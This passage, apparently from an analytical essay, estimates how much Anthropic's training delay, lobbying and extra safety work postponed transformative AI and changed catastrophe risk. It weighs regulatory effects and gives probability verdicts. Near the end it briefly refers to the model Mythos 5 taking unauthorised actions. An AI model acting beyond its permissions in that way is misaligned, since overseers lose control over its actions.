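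The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt at first. A company trying to reach the frontier would face the same evaluators and delays as Anthropic, but with far less money. That could reduce the risk of a careless newcomer while giving the current leaders more power.

Anthropic's lobbying is a reason for suspicion. In October Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state rules, and the government could have stopped a model only by persuading a federal judge of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Amodei's essay goes much further than the bill, and he now says that states should be free to be stricter than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz supports that position but doubts that the testing and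 reporting rules would bind a company that wanted to get around them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept another as its real policy.

So the charge of self-interest should lower confidence that a law would reduce risk. It doesn't change the estimate of how long the training run is delayed, because a six-week delay is the same length whatever the motive.

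### Step 6: the verdicts

**Distance.** Anthropic's decisions probably delayed transformative AI by about three weeks, though anything from no delay to two months is plausible. There is about an 85% chance that they delayed it at all, and perhaps a 5% chance that they brought it nearer. That could happen, for example, if a higher share price helps Anthropic buy more chips, or if the warnings persuade a government to race to build it.

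The clearest test of the estimate will come in January. If Anthropic extends the delay, the estimate should rise. If outside evaluators find that the November date was never realistic, most of the estimated delay disappears. If Congress adds a mandatory wait to a bill that looks likely to pass, the law could soon matter more than everything Anthropic has done on its own. A matching delay at Google and OpenAI would also raise the estimate, because transformative AI would arrive later even if Anthropic wasn't going to be first.

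**Risk.** The decisions probably lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe slightly, but confidence in this is only about 60%. This judgement rests more on the extra safety work than on the extra weeks. Confidence should rise if evaluators find that Anthropic's next model takes fewer unauthorised actions than Mythos 5 and that its weights are much harder to steal. It should fall below 50% if the reassigned staff soon return to their old teams, or if a less careful rival takes a clear lead in the meantime.
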